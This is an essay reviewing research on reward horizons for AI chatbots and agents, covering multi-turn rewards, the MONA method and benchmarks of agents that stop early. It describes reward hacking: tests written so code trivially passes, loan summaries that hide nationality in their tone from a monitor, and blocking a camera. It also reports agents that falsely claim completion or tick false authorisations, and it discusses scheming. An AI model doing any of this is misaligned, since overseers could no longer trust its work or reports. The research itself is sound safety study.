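In one example, a simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another reply first asked about the user's needs. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the code was wrong and the question delayed the answer. When Wu and colleagues simulated two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher than the code.

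They also asked 201 people to write documents with one of several chatbots. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time on the work. In a separate test on questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. The drawback was that it also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%.

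In a successor from October 2026, *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues trained an assistant to try to anticipate the user's objections. It drafted an answer, predicted the user's reply and revised the draft up to three times before showing it. The reward covered the whole conversation, with a small deduction for the user's effort. Accuracy on maths problems was 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Under the same reward, training the assistant to predict replies meant users had to send 8% fewer messages on coding tasks and 17% fewer on writing tasks. When the researchers pushed it to ask more questions, its scores fell on all three kinds of task.

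The experiment also suggests that a longer horizon may not be enough. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the same whole-conversation reward still ended its coding and writing conversations after the first draft, without using the user's feedback. The untrained model had always stopped there in writing tasks, so training may have had no conversations beyond the first draft to reinforce, just as it had few uses of a rarely tried tool to reinforce in the game experiments.

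Other successors change how they assign reward to each turn, or how much time the reward covers. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives every turn its own reward. In a maths tutoring example, the first turn soon received the highest reward, reflecting the value of clearing up an ambiguity early. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) covers several sessions with an assistant that remembers the user's preferences, and found higher task success with less user effort. Its simulated users behaved unrealistically in complex tasks such as coding, so the benchmark excludes coding.

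### Costs that build up over months

Some harms may take longer than several sessions to appear. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, Google, November 2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean a focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. This is a fault in how developers choose what to optimise, and is different from the myopic cognition that some safety researchers want. The paper reviews studies of long-term AI use and groups the possible harms into four kinds.

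Cognitive capacity may decline when people stop practising a skill. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. People also need that expertise to check the AI's work. Chatbots that agree too readily can harm relational health by leaving users less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict or repair the relationship. But practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot may help someone handle the real one with more confidence.

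Users can feel better at first, because a chatbot is always available and rarely shows anger or disappointment. The same qualities may lead to emotional dependence and make ordinary disagreement harder to tolerate. Agency and identity can also suffer. People who regularly ask a chatbot for advice may come to trust their own intuition less, and workers who hand over the central part of a task may no longer feel that the result is theirs.

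Users see the benefits of a conversation before they rate it, but the harms build up over many conversations. A user could honestly give every conversation full marks and still be worse off after a year. Denton and colleagues add that effects on individuals could spread to workplaces and communities, for example if many people's ideas become more alike.

Much of their evidence concerns the use of AI in general, and they don't claim that training is the only cause. Even an accurate answer can weaken a skill by sparing the user practice. Later ratings would help only if users noticed the loss and connected it with the chatbot.

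Optimising for the longer term can also do harm if the measure is poor. Recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for people, first optimised for clicks and likes. Denton and colleagues explain that platforms then tried to optimise for longer-term value, but mostly measured it by retention and continued engagement, which can make problems such as addiction worse. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would carry the same risk if the company judged satisfaction by how often people came back.

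### The evidence from AI tutors

AI tutors offer a partial test of the claim about cognitive capacity, because a tutor that just gave students the answers might please them but teach them little. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers were to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Results improved by 0.258 standard deviations (p = 0.029) across all students assigned to the tutor, although only 69% engaged with it. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. In over 90% of conversations, students used the tutor to build understanding instead of just asking for answers.

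*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied an AI tutor on Khan Academy in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

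Regular use of AI therefore doesn't always weaken learning, though it can. Denton and colleagues accept that AI can support learning when its designers are careful and students have suitable guidance. Teachers directed the lessons in Sierra Leone, which may explain some of the benefit, but the trials also differed in country, age group and product. None of them compared a tutor trained on immediate ratings with one trained on later results, so they provide little evidence about the timing of feedback. Eight weeks is also too short to detect the kind of gradual loss reported among the cancer specialists.

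### Slow outcomes, wrong simulations and paternalism

Denton and colleagues acknowledge that long-term outcomes are slow to measure and hard to trace to particular answers, because many other things affect people's lives. Models also change quickly. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a year-long study of one version would describe a model several updates old. Developers could randomly assign users to different versions and compare them months later. This would show whether a version caused harm, but not which of its answers were responsible.

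A delay of a few days is more practical. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks for one rating after a conversation and another when a related email appears, on average 44 hours later. In a two-week trial, eight people gave both ratings for 71 conversations. They changed their trust rating for 40 of these conversations, lowering it for 32. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it was no longer in force.

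This shows that delayed ratings are feasible, but it is weak evidence about whether they rise or fall. Of the five measures, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). With five independent measures, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 more than a fifth of the time.

Simulation avoids the wait, but the simulation can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do less damage when they don't depend on what the chatbot said, because the chatbot then isn't rewarded for encouraging them. When they replaced their large world model with Llama-2-7B itself, true usefulness fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

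A chatbot trained with a simulated user can adapt to the simulator's consistent errors. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with, then tested them with 283 people. Training with a language model told to play a user improved the assistant's scores in simulation, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, which is no detectable gain. Training with a simulator built from real users' messages raised this to 58%. In a separate automated test, larger role-playing simulators brought no further improvement.

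CollabLLM did well with real people even though it was trained with a role-playing simulator. The participants all used it to write documents over at least eight turns, and that task may have been closer to its training than the open-ended conversations Suh and colleagues studied. Zeng and colleagues tested their assistant only on simulated users, so its gains may not carry over to real people.

Some may object that overriding what people want now is paternalistic, even when the forecast is accurate. Denton and colleagues agree that ideas of well-being vary between people and cultures, and don't want developers to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. The objection is weak against the shopping study, because participants judged the outcomes themselves and buyers decided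 whether to return their purchases. It is stronger when someone understands and accepts the downside, such as a person who just wants an answer and doesn't want to learn how to find it.

Later approval can also mislead, because a chatbot may change what its user wants. Someone who has become dependent on it might rate it highly a year later because of that dependence. A system rewarded for approval in a year's time would have an incentive to change what its users want before then. This is one reason to keep the horizon short and use an overseer's present judgement of future value as the reward.

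## The case that a short horizon is a safeguard

Defenders of a short horizon worry about plans that take many steps to succeed and that human overseers don't recognise as harmful. An agent might behave well until nobody is checking, or take an early step that makes it easier to score well later. They argue that if training never reinforces an action for its distant results, it gives the agent no incentive to learn such plans.

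Suppose the company asks the database agent to write a checklist for the move and then carry it out. A grader scores the checklist immediately and later scores the move by the share of items the agent completed. Say a thorough checklist earns 0.8 and the agent completes 60% of it, for a total of 1.4. A thin checklist with no restore test earns only 0.6, but the agent completes all of it, for a total of 1.6. Training on the total teaches the agent to write thin checklists, but training each step only on its own score teaches it to write thorough ones, because the score for the move then has no effect on how it writes the checklist.

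A short horizon can work as a safeguard even if the grader never discovers the trick, as long as the grader prefers the better checklist. Most defences against reward hacking need someone to notice the hack and correct the reward, which becomes harder as agents learn strategies that people don't understand.

### Early proposals

Two families of algorithms, TAMER and COACH, already used myopic reinforcement learning when Leike and colleagues discussed it in 2018. In both, a person gives feedback on individual actions as the agent learns, so a user could teach an agent to do a backflip without being able to do one. Leike and colleagues thought this approach might be enough for tasks where people can easily tell which actions deserve credit.

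Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) builds the short horizon into the agent's planning instead of its training. Holtman's agent acts indefinitely, but it chooses each action by planning in a model of the world that covers only the next N steps. He lists three benefits:

- The agent never invests in new capabilities that take more than N steps to pay off, so overseers can interpret its actions more easily.
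- Mistakes in the reward function about the far future have no immediate effect on safety.
- If the agent and its human opponents ever came into open conflict, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

The designer guarantees the short horizon here by writing N into the planner. A language model has no such setting, and its developers can influence how far ahead it plans only indirectly, for example through training.

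In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith argues that the most typical kind of dangerous system plans strategically towards long-term objectives. Such a system has time to gain power and use it, and may give something up now, for example by pretending to be aligned, so that it is deployed later. A system with short-term objectives is on "a much tighter schedule", so it has weaker reasons to seek power or make such sacrifices. Carlsmith thinks short-term objectives might well help, but he warns that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time, or might manipulate whatever clock defines its horizon.

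His later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguishes the length of an episode from whether a system's goals extend beyond it. Training doesn't directly encourage goals beyond the episode. It also penalises them when they lead a system to give up reward within the episode, though a system that performs well in training as part of a longer plan avoids this penalty. Carlsmith notes that this argument applies equally to episodes of five minutes and of a year. But a misaligned system with a year-long episode can behave much like a schemer even if it wants nothing beyond the episode. Short episodes therefore provide some protection against long plans, whether or not they affect which goals a system develops.

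### How MONA works

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the idea into a training method for language-model agents called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, which is how the database agent learned to write thin checklists. Agents learn useful long-term strategies the same way, including some that no person would have thought of.

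MONA removes later rewards from the credit for an action. This alone would leave the agent with no reason to prepare for later steps, so MONA adds an approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Let r0 be the action's immediate reward, r1, r2 and so on the rewards for later steps, and A0 the approval reward.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
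|---|---|---|
| What training maximises when the agent chooses an action | The average of r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + ... to the end of the episode | r0 + A0 |
| Where foresight comes from | The rewards that actually follow | The overseer's prediction |

To train a neural network this way, the researchers record complete runs, cut them into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and then apply the usual training update. The trained agent can still work through a long task, and it needs no approval after training.

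The approval can come from a person, a reward model, a hand-written rule or an AI judge. The overseer may evaluate an action carefully, but should not base the approval on what the action actually leads to. Ordinary RLHF for chatbots is similar when raters judge single replies. MONA would make more difference to agents that take many steps, because developers usually credit every step according to the final result.

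Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an agent has an incentive to influence its present situation and present rewards, but not later ones. The present rewards include the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. MONA is meant to prevent only multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high return. It can't prevent flattery, for example, because a single flattering reply can earn a high rating.

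### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in small settings they designed to contain a multi-step hack. To isolate the effect of the horizon, they gave both methods the same rewards and changed only how far back training assigned credit.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2024, wrote ten tests for each of a set of short Python problems and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that the code passed. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

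After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned the hack. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned higher training reward, but MONA scored higher on a separate set of good tests.

Neither method rewarded the model for coverage. The MONA model seems to have kept writing varied tests because it gained nothing from narrowing them. This is encouraging, but if the model had written narrow tests from the start, MONA with the same judge would have done little to broaden them.

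In the second experiment, the same model summarised invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. The researchers biased the data so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Judging applicants by whether their income exceeded their expenses gave the rewarded decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

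The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4, and the MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model had learned to describe English applicants' finances more negatively and then to use the tone of the summary in its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's didn't.

The monitor detected almost nothing under either method, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. The penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality by reversing the penalty's sign, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

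The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and a penalty of 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering a hole, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera with a box and deliver two. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, twice the limit, so the hack increases the total reward whenever the agent has time to finish it.

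The researchers set the approval by calculating how well an agent that behaved as intended could expect to do from each position. The agent did not learn the hack with a one-step horizon, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with large errors, it performed well without hacking at some horizons. When they used MONA to retrain a neural network that always blocked the camera, it switched to delivering one box. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour earns the most reward, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

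A further experiment, in which two agents competed in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude by taking turns winning at low prices. The agents tried various ways of signalling to each other but ended up bidding competitively under both methods.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that MONA can remove the incentive for a multi-step hack that models learn under ordinary training. They are weaker evidence of how often such hacks would arise in real work, because the researchers built in the loopholes and the language-model tasks had only two steps.

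### When approval depends on results

MONA stops working if the approval depends on what an action leads to. In a variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The agent quickly learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would decide by nationality. Although training still had a one-step horizon, the approval now depended on the later result.

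Farquhar and colleagues disagree with the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, which shows raters a simulated result before they judge a conversation. They argue that for systems with superhuman abilities it will be safer to rely on the overseer's foresight and to deal with single-step problems, such as flattery, by other means. Hindsight protects a rater whom the chatbot has misled, but it also rewards any route to a result that looks good, including routes the rater doesn't understand. An agent that runs a company's computers may have many such routes, so the case for foresight is stronger there than for a chatbot that recommends televisions, which probably has few.

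### Why there is no guarantee

The argument for a short horizon is hard to turn into a proof, partly because an agent that looks further ahead doesn't always earn more. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent chooses between two paths of three steps each. A one-step agent takes the upper path and earns 91, the highest possible total, while a two-step agent takes the lower path and earns −91.

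An agent might have to choose between an upper path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a lower path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. If it considers only the first step, it compares 1 with −1 and goes up. If it considers two steps, it compares totals of −9 and 9 and goes down. If it considers all three, it compares totals of 91 and −91 and goes up again.

An agent can find a hack by luck, just as the one-step agent does well by luck. If the first step of a long hack scores well on its own, myopic training will reinforce it, and the agent may then find the rest of the hack within its short horizon. Under the heading "No Guarantees", the researchers say this prevents a straightforward proof that myopic optimisation rules out a certain class of hacks. They consider accidental discovery much less dangerous than a deliberate search, and very unlikely for long-term hacks whose results look good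 but aren't. They also warn that a model may pursue hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere, even if its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage them.

### Later tests and Google DeepMind's assessment

There has been little independent testing. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original team's released data from a neural-network version of that experiment. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples to predict whether an action was part of the intended behaviour or the hack.

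| Share of runs | Ordinary training | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with Heath's best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hacks the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent does the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns confirm what the released data contain, but Heath did not repeat that training. The third column comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. That agent failed at nearly everything and so had little opportunity to hack, which makes the zero in its column weak evidence of safety. Heath suggests that the main difficulty now is building learned approval good enough to teach the task without making hacking possible again.

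*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that reward hacking may become more pronounced in longer tasks, because a model can exploit the reward through a series of actions instead of one shortcut. If so, methods like MONA would become more useful, but the paper leaves the question to future work.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), lists a limited planning horizon among several designs that could prevent reward hacking even when nobody detects it. Shah and colleagues expect the limit to reduce performance, and warn that a naive version might produce agents incapable of long-term planning. They propose approval feedback as a remedy. They argue that an overseer may be able to judge work they couldn't have produced, just as a programmer can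 often see that a test covers an important case without having thought of writing it.

Shah and colleagues also say that most methods of limiting optimisation are untested in frontier systems, and that the notable exception is myopic training with approval. Calling it an exception seems generous, since the only language model in the MONA experiments was Gemini 1.5 Flash. The assessment also isn't independent, because Rohin Shah was the senior author of the MONA paper and several of his co-authors worked on both papers. Shah and colleagues do call for more experiments on whether such methods can be competitive.

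### Lost performance and the demand for long tasks

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance. MONA discourages strategies that people can't understand, whether they are harmful or excellent.

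For this reason they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak to do catastrophic harm through reward hacking. They preferred better monitoring, and would keep MONA for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Suppose an agent whose task is to make money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to hide the code by compressing it. Under MONA, the agent would gain nothing from compressing the code unless the overseer thought that step looked useful.

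How much performance a short horizon loses depends on the approval reward. When Ma and colleagues used discounting to shorten the horizon, without any approval reward, their agents solved fewer hard tasks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval would make MONA as good as the best possible strategy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Developers can also choose an intermediate horizon, counting the rewards for the next few steps and using approval after that. In Camera Dropbox, this generally improved performance but made hacking more likely.

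A related objection is that customers want long tasks done. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith expects demand for systems that run factories, manage experiments and pursue other long-term objectives. He accepts that short-sighted systems could do parts of this work, including drafting long-term plans, while people stay in charge, but he expects competition to push companies towards fuller automation.

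MONA partly answers this objection, because an agent can carry out a month-long project without being trained on the final result. But the overseer has to judge the individual steps well enough, and each step must be too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage within it. For a very capable agent, the steps may have to be very short. A developer who relies on approval would then need many good judgements, while a competitor could reward only the finished project.

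### Dependence on the overseer's foresight

The overseer's approval can limit both what the agent learns and how safe it is. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing this approval roughly from safest to least safe. At the safe end, overseers approve an action only if it would help them complete the task themselves. This is very restrictive, because people can recognise many good plans they couldn't carry out. The researchers usually prefer to have the overseer predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next.

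An overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but the forecaster may not share the overseer's aims. In the loan example, traders might notice that a summary's tone reveals nationality. They would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the prediction was high. Simulating the outcome is less safe still. The least safe option is to wait for the real result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

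A short horizon can also give a system more incentive to cause some harms. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of a recommender system that learns to show clickbait, which increases engagement now but reduces the user's trust later. If an honest headline gives a reward of 1 every day, while clickbait gives 2 on the first day and 0.5 on each later day, clickbait has the higher total for the first two days. The totals are equal at 3 after three days, and the honest headline has the higher total from then on. A longer horizon would correct this system, but in other cases it rewards manipulation. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

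Approval could also correct the one-day system by deducting points for clickbait, but only if the overseer anticipates the loss of trust. Denton and colleagues list slow harms, such as fading skills and dependence, some of which are easy to miss in a single conversation. MONA requires the overseer to foresee such harms and rules out delayed measurements of them, though the measurements may be easier to get.

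### Short-sighted training and far-sighted systems

The safety argument is about what training rewards, but as Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a system can look further ahead than it was trained to. Developers search for systems that do well in training without directly choosing the systems' objectives, so a short-sighted objective is hard to guarantee. He adds that short-sightedness is a fairly coarse property, so it may be easier to produce and check for than most other properties.

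MONA isn't meant to produce a system that thinks only about the present. Its approval reward is designed to encourage actions that are useful later, and Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs. They also cite Richard Ngo, who has questioned the value of myopic optimisation because a model might learn to do its own optimising while it works.

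Holtman's agent avoids this difficulty because its planner has an explicit limit, but nobody trains today's leading agents that way. For a language model, MONA removes one source of harmful long-term plans, the reinforcement of plans that happened to earn reward. The model could still acquire long-term goals from its earlier training text, or infer them from the far-sighted actions its overseer approves. MONA therefore offers less reassurance about scheming from those causes than about reward hacking.

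### Why agents could still cut corners

The case for a short horizon is compatible with the complaint that agents skip checks. MONA shortens the chain of results that training optimises, but adds an overseer's judgement about the long term to the reward. In the button example, a purely myopic agent presses the button to gain 1 point now and loses 10 later. A MONA agent would learn not to press it if the overseer foresaw the loss and gave pressing an approval of −10.

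The same applies to the backup test. Under ordinary training, the agent tests the backup only if q·s·d·R > c. Under MONA, the grader's verdict on the finished job usually comes at a later step, so the left-hand side disappears from the decision. Suppose the overseer gives a reward b for a restore test, and let p be how much more likely the agent is to receive it by running the test than by skipping it. The agent now benefits from testing if

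p·b > c

The overseer can set b with the later harm in mind, so L can now affect the agent's decision. With c = 0.03 and b = 0.1, the agent tests the backup if p is above 0.3. If b equals the user's full expected gain of 8, the agent tests it if p is above about 0.004. But an overseer who reads only the agent's summary may approve a false claim of having tested the backup just as readily as a real test. In that case p is zero, and no value of b is large enough to make the agent run the test.

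Farquhar and colleagues identify a similar weakness in their programming experiment. The model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer instead of solving the problem. This takes only one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. They argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect, and advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

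Poor approval could make early stopping worse. Suppose the database agent has finished half the job and can collect its reward at once by declaring success. With R = 1 and d = 0.1, stopping is worth 0.9 on average. If the agent carries on, its final reward comes at a later step and doesn't count towards the present choice. To discourage stopping, the overseer has to value carrying on at more than 0.9 or penalise the premature report, and can't do either reliably without knowing that half the job is unfinished.

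## The case that agents misjudge when they are finished

An agent that stops halfway may think it has finished. On this view, agents stop early because they can't tell how much work remains or have no reliable criterion for success, rather than because training taught them to prefer a quick reward. The database agent that found another server's log made this kind of mistake.

An agent can make this mistake in two places in the skipping inequality. Suppose it shares the user's priorities and runs a check whenever it thinks that q·s·L > c. It has to estimate q, the chance of a hidden defect. With the earlier numbers, it would skip the restore test only if it were almost certain that the backup worked.

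An agent can also be wrong about s, the chance that the check finds the defect, so it can check a great deal and still misjudge whether it is finished. For example, if it tests a backup by restoring the one for the wrong server, s is zero no matter how carefully it does the restore or how many times it repeats the test.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Learned habit | Misjudgement |
|---|---|---|
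| Graders in training are weak | More early stopping | No difference |
| Someone asks the agent what is left | The agent readily names omissions | The agent repeats that the work is complete |
| Someone gives the agent an exact criterion for success | Little change, unless the agent expects a check | Fewer early stops |

Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 usually admitted omissions as soon as he asked, which fits the habit explanation. The prediction about graders is hard to test because a weak grader may also prevent an agent from learning what finished work looks like. If training never penalises leaving a backup untested, the agent may sincerely believe that a database move is finished once the data is copied. If agents stopped early more often after training with weak graders, that would then point to a fault in training, but it would not show that they knew they had left work undone.

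### Time-outs and false finishes

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, tested 17 models on 46 long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data-processing program. Runs generally had a budget of 90 minutes. The benchmark divides each task into K subtasks, gives each a score r from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average:

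R = (w1r1 + w2r2 + ... + wKrK) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wK)

The weights w are equal by default, but the final goal gets more where needed. Some subtasks are pass-or-fail, while others allow partial credit, for example for coming close to a published result. A run counts as solved if R is at least 0.95. If the database move had five equally weighted subtasks and the agent did everything except the restore test, R would be 0.8 and the run would count as unsolved.

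Agents solved the task in only 50 of the 782 runs. Of the 660 unsolved runs for which the researchers give a cause of ending, the time limit cut off 518 and the agent ended 124 itself. In 14 of those 124, which the researchers call false finishes, R was at least 0.75. Half of these 14 were on one task, where seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left.

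A preference for quick reward doesn't easily explain the time-outs, since those agents were still working. But the time-outs don't show what the agents would have done later, and some of the 518 might have stopped too soon if given another hour.

The seven models that stopped on the same task may all have missed the same requirement. Most of the reward in this benchmark comes from hidden tests that are harder than the visible ones, so an agent can fix every error it sees and still fall short, which supports the misjudgement explanation. However, the other 110 voluntary stops had scores below 0.75, and those of one model, Kimi K2.6, averaged only 0.11. An agent that scores this low has probably not just overlooked a final detail. It may have misread the task, given up, or learned to stop when the work gets hard, and the score alone cannot show which.

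### Agents that can't find the way forward

Early stopping was much more common in a benchmark where agents had to work out whom to contact and what to do next. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) has 47 simulated cases built from real patient-advocacy work. To get a patient a new walker, for example, the agent must find out which insurer pays, obtain a prescription, order the walker and get the patient's permission to act. The agent can take up to 150 actions and is given a short brief, but not the list of outcomes the grader requires.

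The researchers ran 14 models three times on each case. Of the 1,053 runs that didn't reach every required outcome, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished, and 219 reached the action limit. In nearly all of the 744, the agent had done some of the work. Reviewers also read the agents' closing summaries without seeing the grades. They found 717 clear claims of completion, of which 233 (32%) were false. Claude Opus 5's claims were true 88% of the time, compared with 30% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Reviewers had to judge whether each claim was clear or hedged, and the first two agreed only moderately (κ = 0.48), so others settled their disagreements.

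These figures also limit how much simple misjudgement can explain. Apart from a few runs that the reviewers excluded, the agent can have clearly claimed completion in at most 233 of the 744 early finishes. In roughly 500 or more, it must have mentioned unfinished work or avoided a clear claim. Many of these agents apparently knew the case was incomplete and stopped anyway, perhaps because they were stuck.

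Vasudevan and colleagues think the main problem was finding a route to the outcome. They gave two models a route that was known to work and measured how often each reached every outcome without breaking a rule. That rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2, so both could evidently do the work when they knew the steps.

However, a route gives the agent its next step, implies when the job is done, and makes continuing easier and more likely to succeed. An agent that had learned to stop when more work isn't worth the effort would also stop less often if given a route, because the hard parts of the job would become easy enough to be worth finishing even under a weak grader. The experiment therefore shows that missing knowledge matters, but it doesn't rule out a learned habit of stopping that takes over when the agent doesn't know what to do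 next.

*BABA-Bench* provides clearer evidence that agents weren't skipping steps just to save effort. Among runs that reached every outcome, those that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for the others. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same case, the rule-breaking run was six steps longer on average and was shorter in only a third of the 75 pairs. A deliberate shortcut would normally save steps, though longer runs also offer more chances to break a rule, which may explain some of the difference.

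The lapses were also consistent. In a case about a mobility scooter, all 16 runs that obtained the required outcomes submitted the same kind of false patient authorisation. In one run, Claude Opus 5 ticked a box stating that the patient had reviewed when the authorisation would end, although it had never asked him and could easily have done so. The agent may have misunderstood what the box required, or training may have taught it that nobody checks whether a ticked box is true, and the transcript is consistent with both explanations.

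Lowering the models' reasoning setting reduced fully valid runs from 29.8% to 10.6% for Gemini and from 44.0% to 17.0% for Muse Spark. The rate at which Muse Spark reached the required outcomes fell by only 8.5 percentage points, so its additional failures were mainly in following rules of procedure, such as those on permissions and evidence. Compared with the length-penalty experiments, this is more direct evidence that reducing reasoning can lead an agent to skip checks. However, it concerns a setting chosen when the agent runs, not a penalty during training.

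### Checking against the wrong criterion

An agent that can't see the grader's criterion has to decide for itself what counts as finished. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several models in different harnesses and looked closely at Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In a harness built from the openJiuwen framework, Kimi failed 45 of 63 hard command-line tasks. It wrote a closing report in 35 of those failures, each time stating that it had verified every specified requirement. Even if it said the same in all 18 successful runs, about two thirds of the runs with this statement failed.

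In three cases the agent had seen a warning and dismissed it. It blamed a defect in its own test program, a problem it thought it had already fixed, or behaviour that existed before it started. Each time, the grader then failed the item the agent had dismissed.

The clearest example is a task to design the circuits of a simple game console, whose simulated video output had to match a reference image exactly. The agent had no copy of the reference, so it built its own model of the console and compared the two outputs. Real repairs reduced the mismatch by more than a factor of 100. The agent then eliminated the rest by comparing frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the circuit. It reported that the output was perfect to the pixel, but the grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

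More checking didn't help. The harness prompts the model to re-check every requirement before it finishes, and it did so in 54 of the 63 tasks. On the console task, Kimi spent seven more turns re-checking with the same faulty comparison and reached the same conclusion. In the inequality, s was close to zero for the remaining defect, and another check used more turns without raising s. The re-check prompt didn't decide the outcome in any of the paired runs the researchers read. The console task was within Kimi's ability, since in another harness it removed the last defect and passed every test.

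This is the best evidence here for misjudgement, because the request to re-check resembles Greenblatt's question but produced the opposite result. The request must have appeared in at least 26 of the 35 failed runs with a closing report, and none of those reports admitted an omission. The comparison is inexact because a request to test again differs from a direct question about what is missing. A sample of failures would also tend to exclude runs in which a re-check led Kimi to admit and repair a fault.

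The study also does not establish that the agent was sincere. The agent may have moved the comparison to a different frame because of an honest error about timing, or through the motivated reasoning that Greenblatt suspects in Claude models. A training process that rewards convincing reports would favour agents that stop looking once a check gives the right number. The researchers counted only one run per task in each configuration, so chance may also explain why one harness succeeded where another failed.

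### How failures divide on longer projects

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on software projects, such as building a compiler, that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. No combination of model and harness passed more than 30% of its attempts. For ten of the twenty projects, an AI judge read the failed attempts and assigned a main cause to each of the 526 failures it could attribute to the agent.

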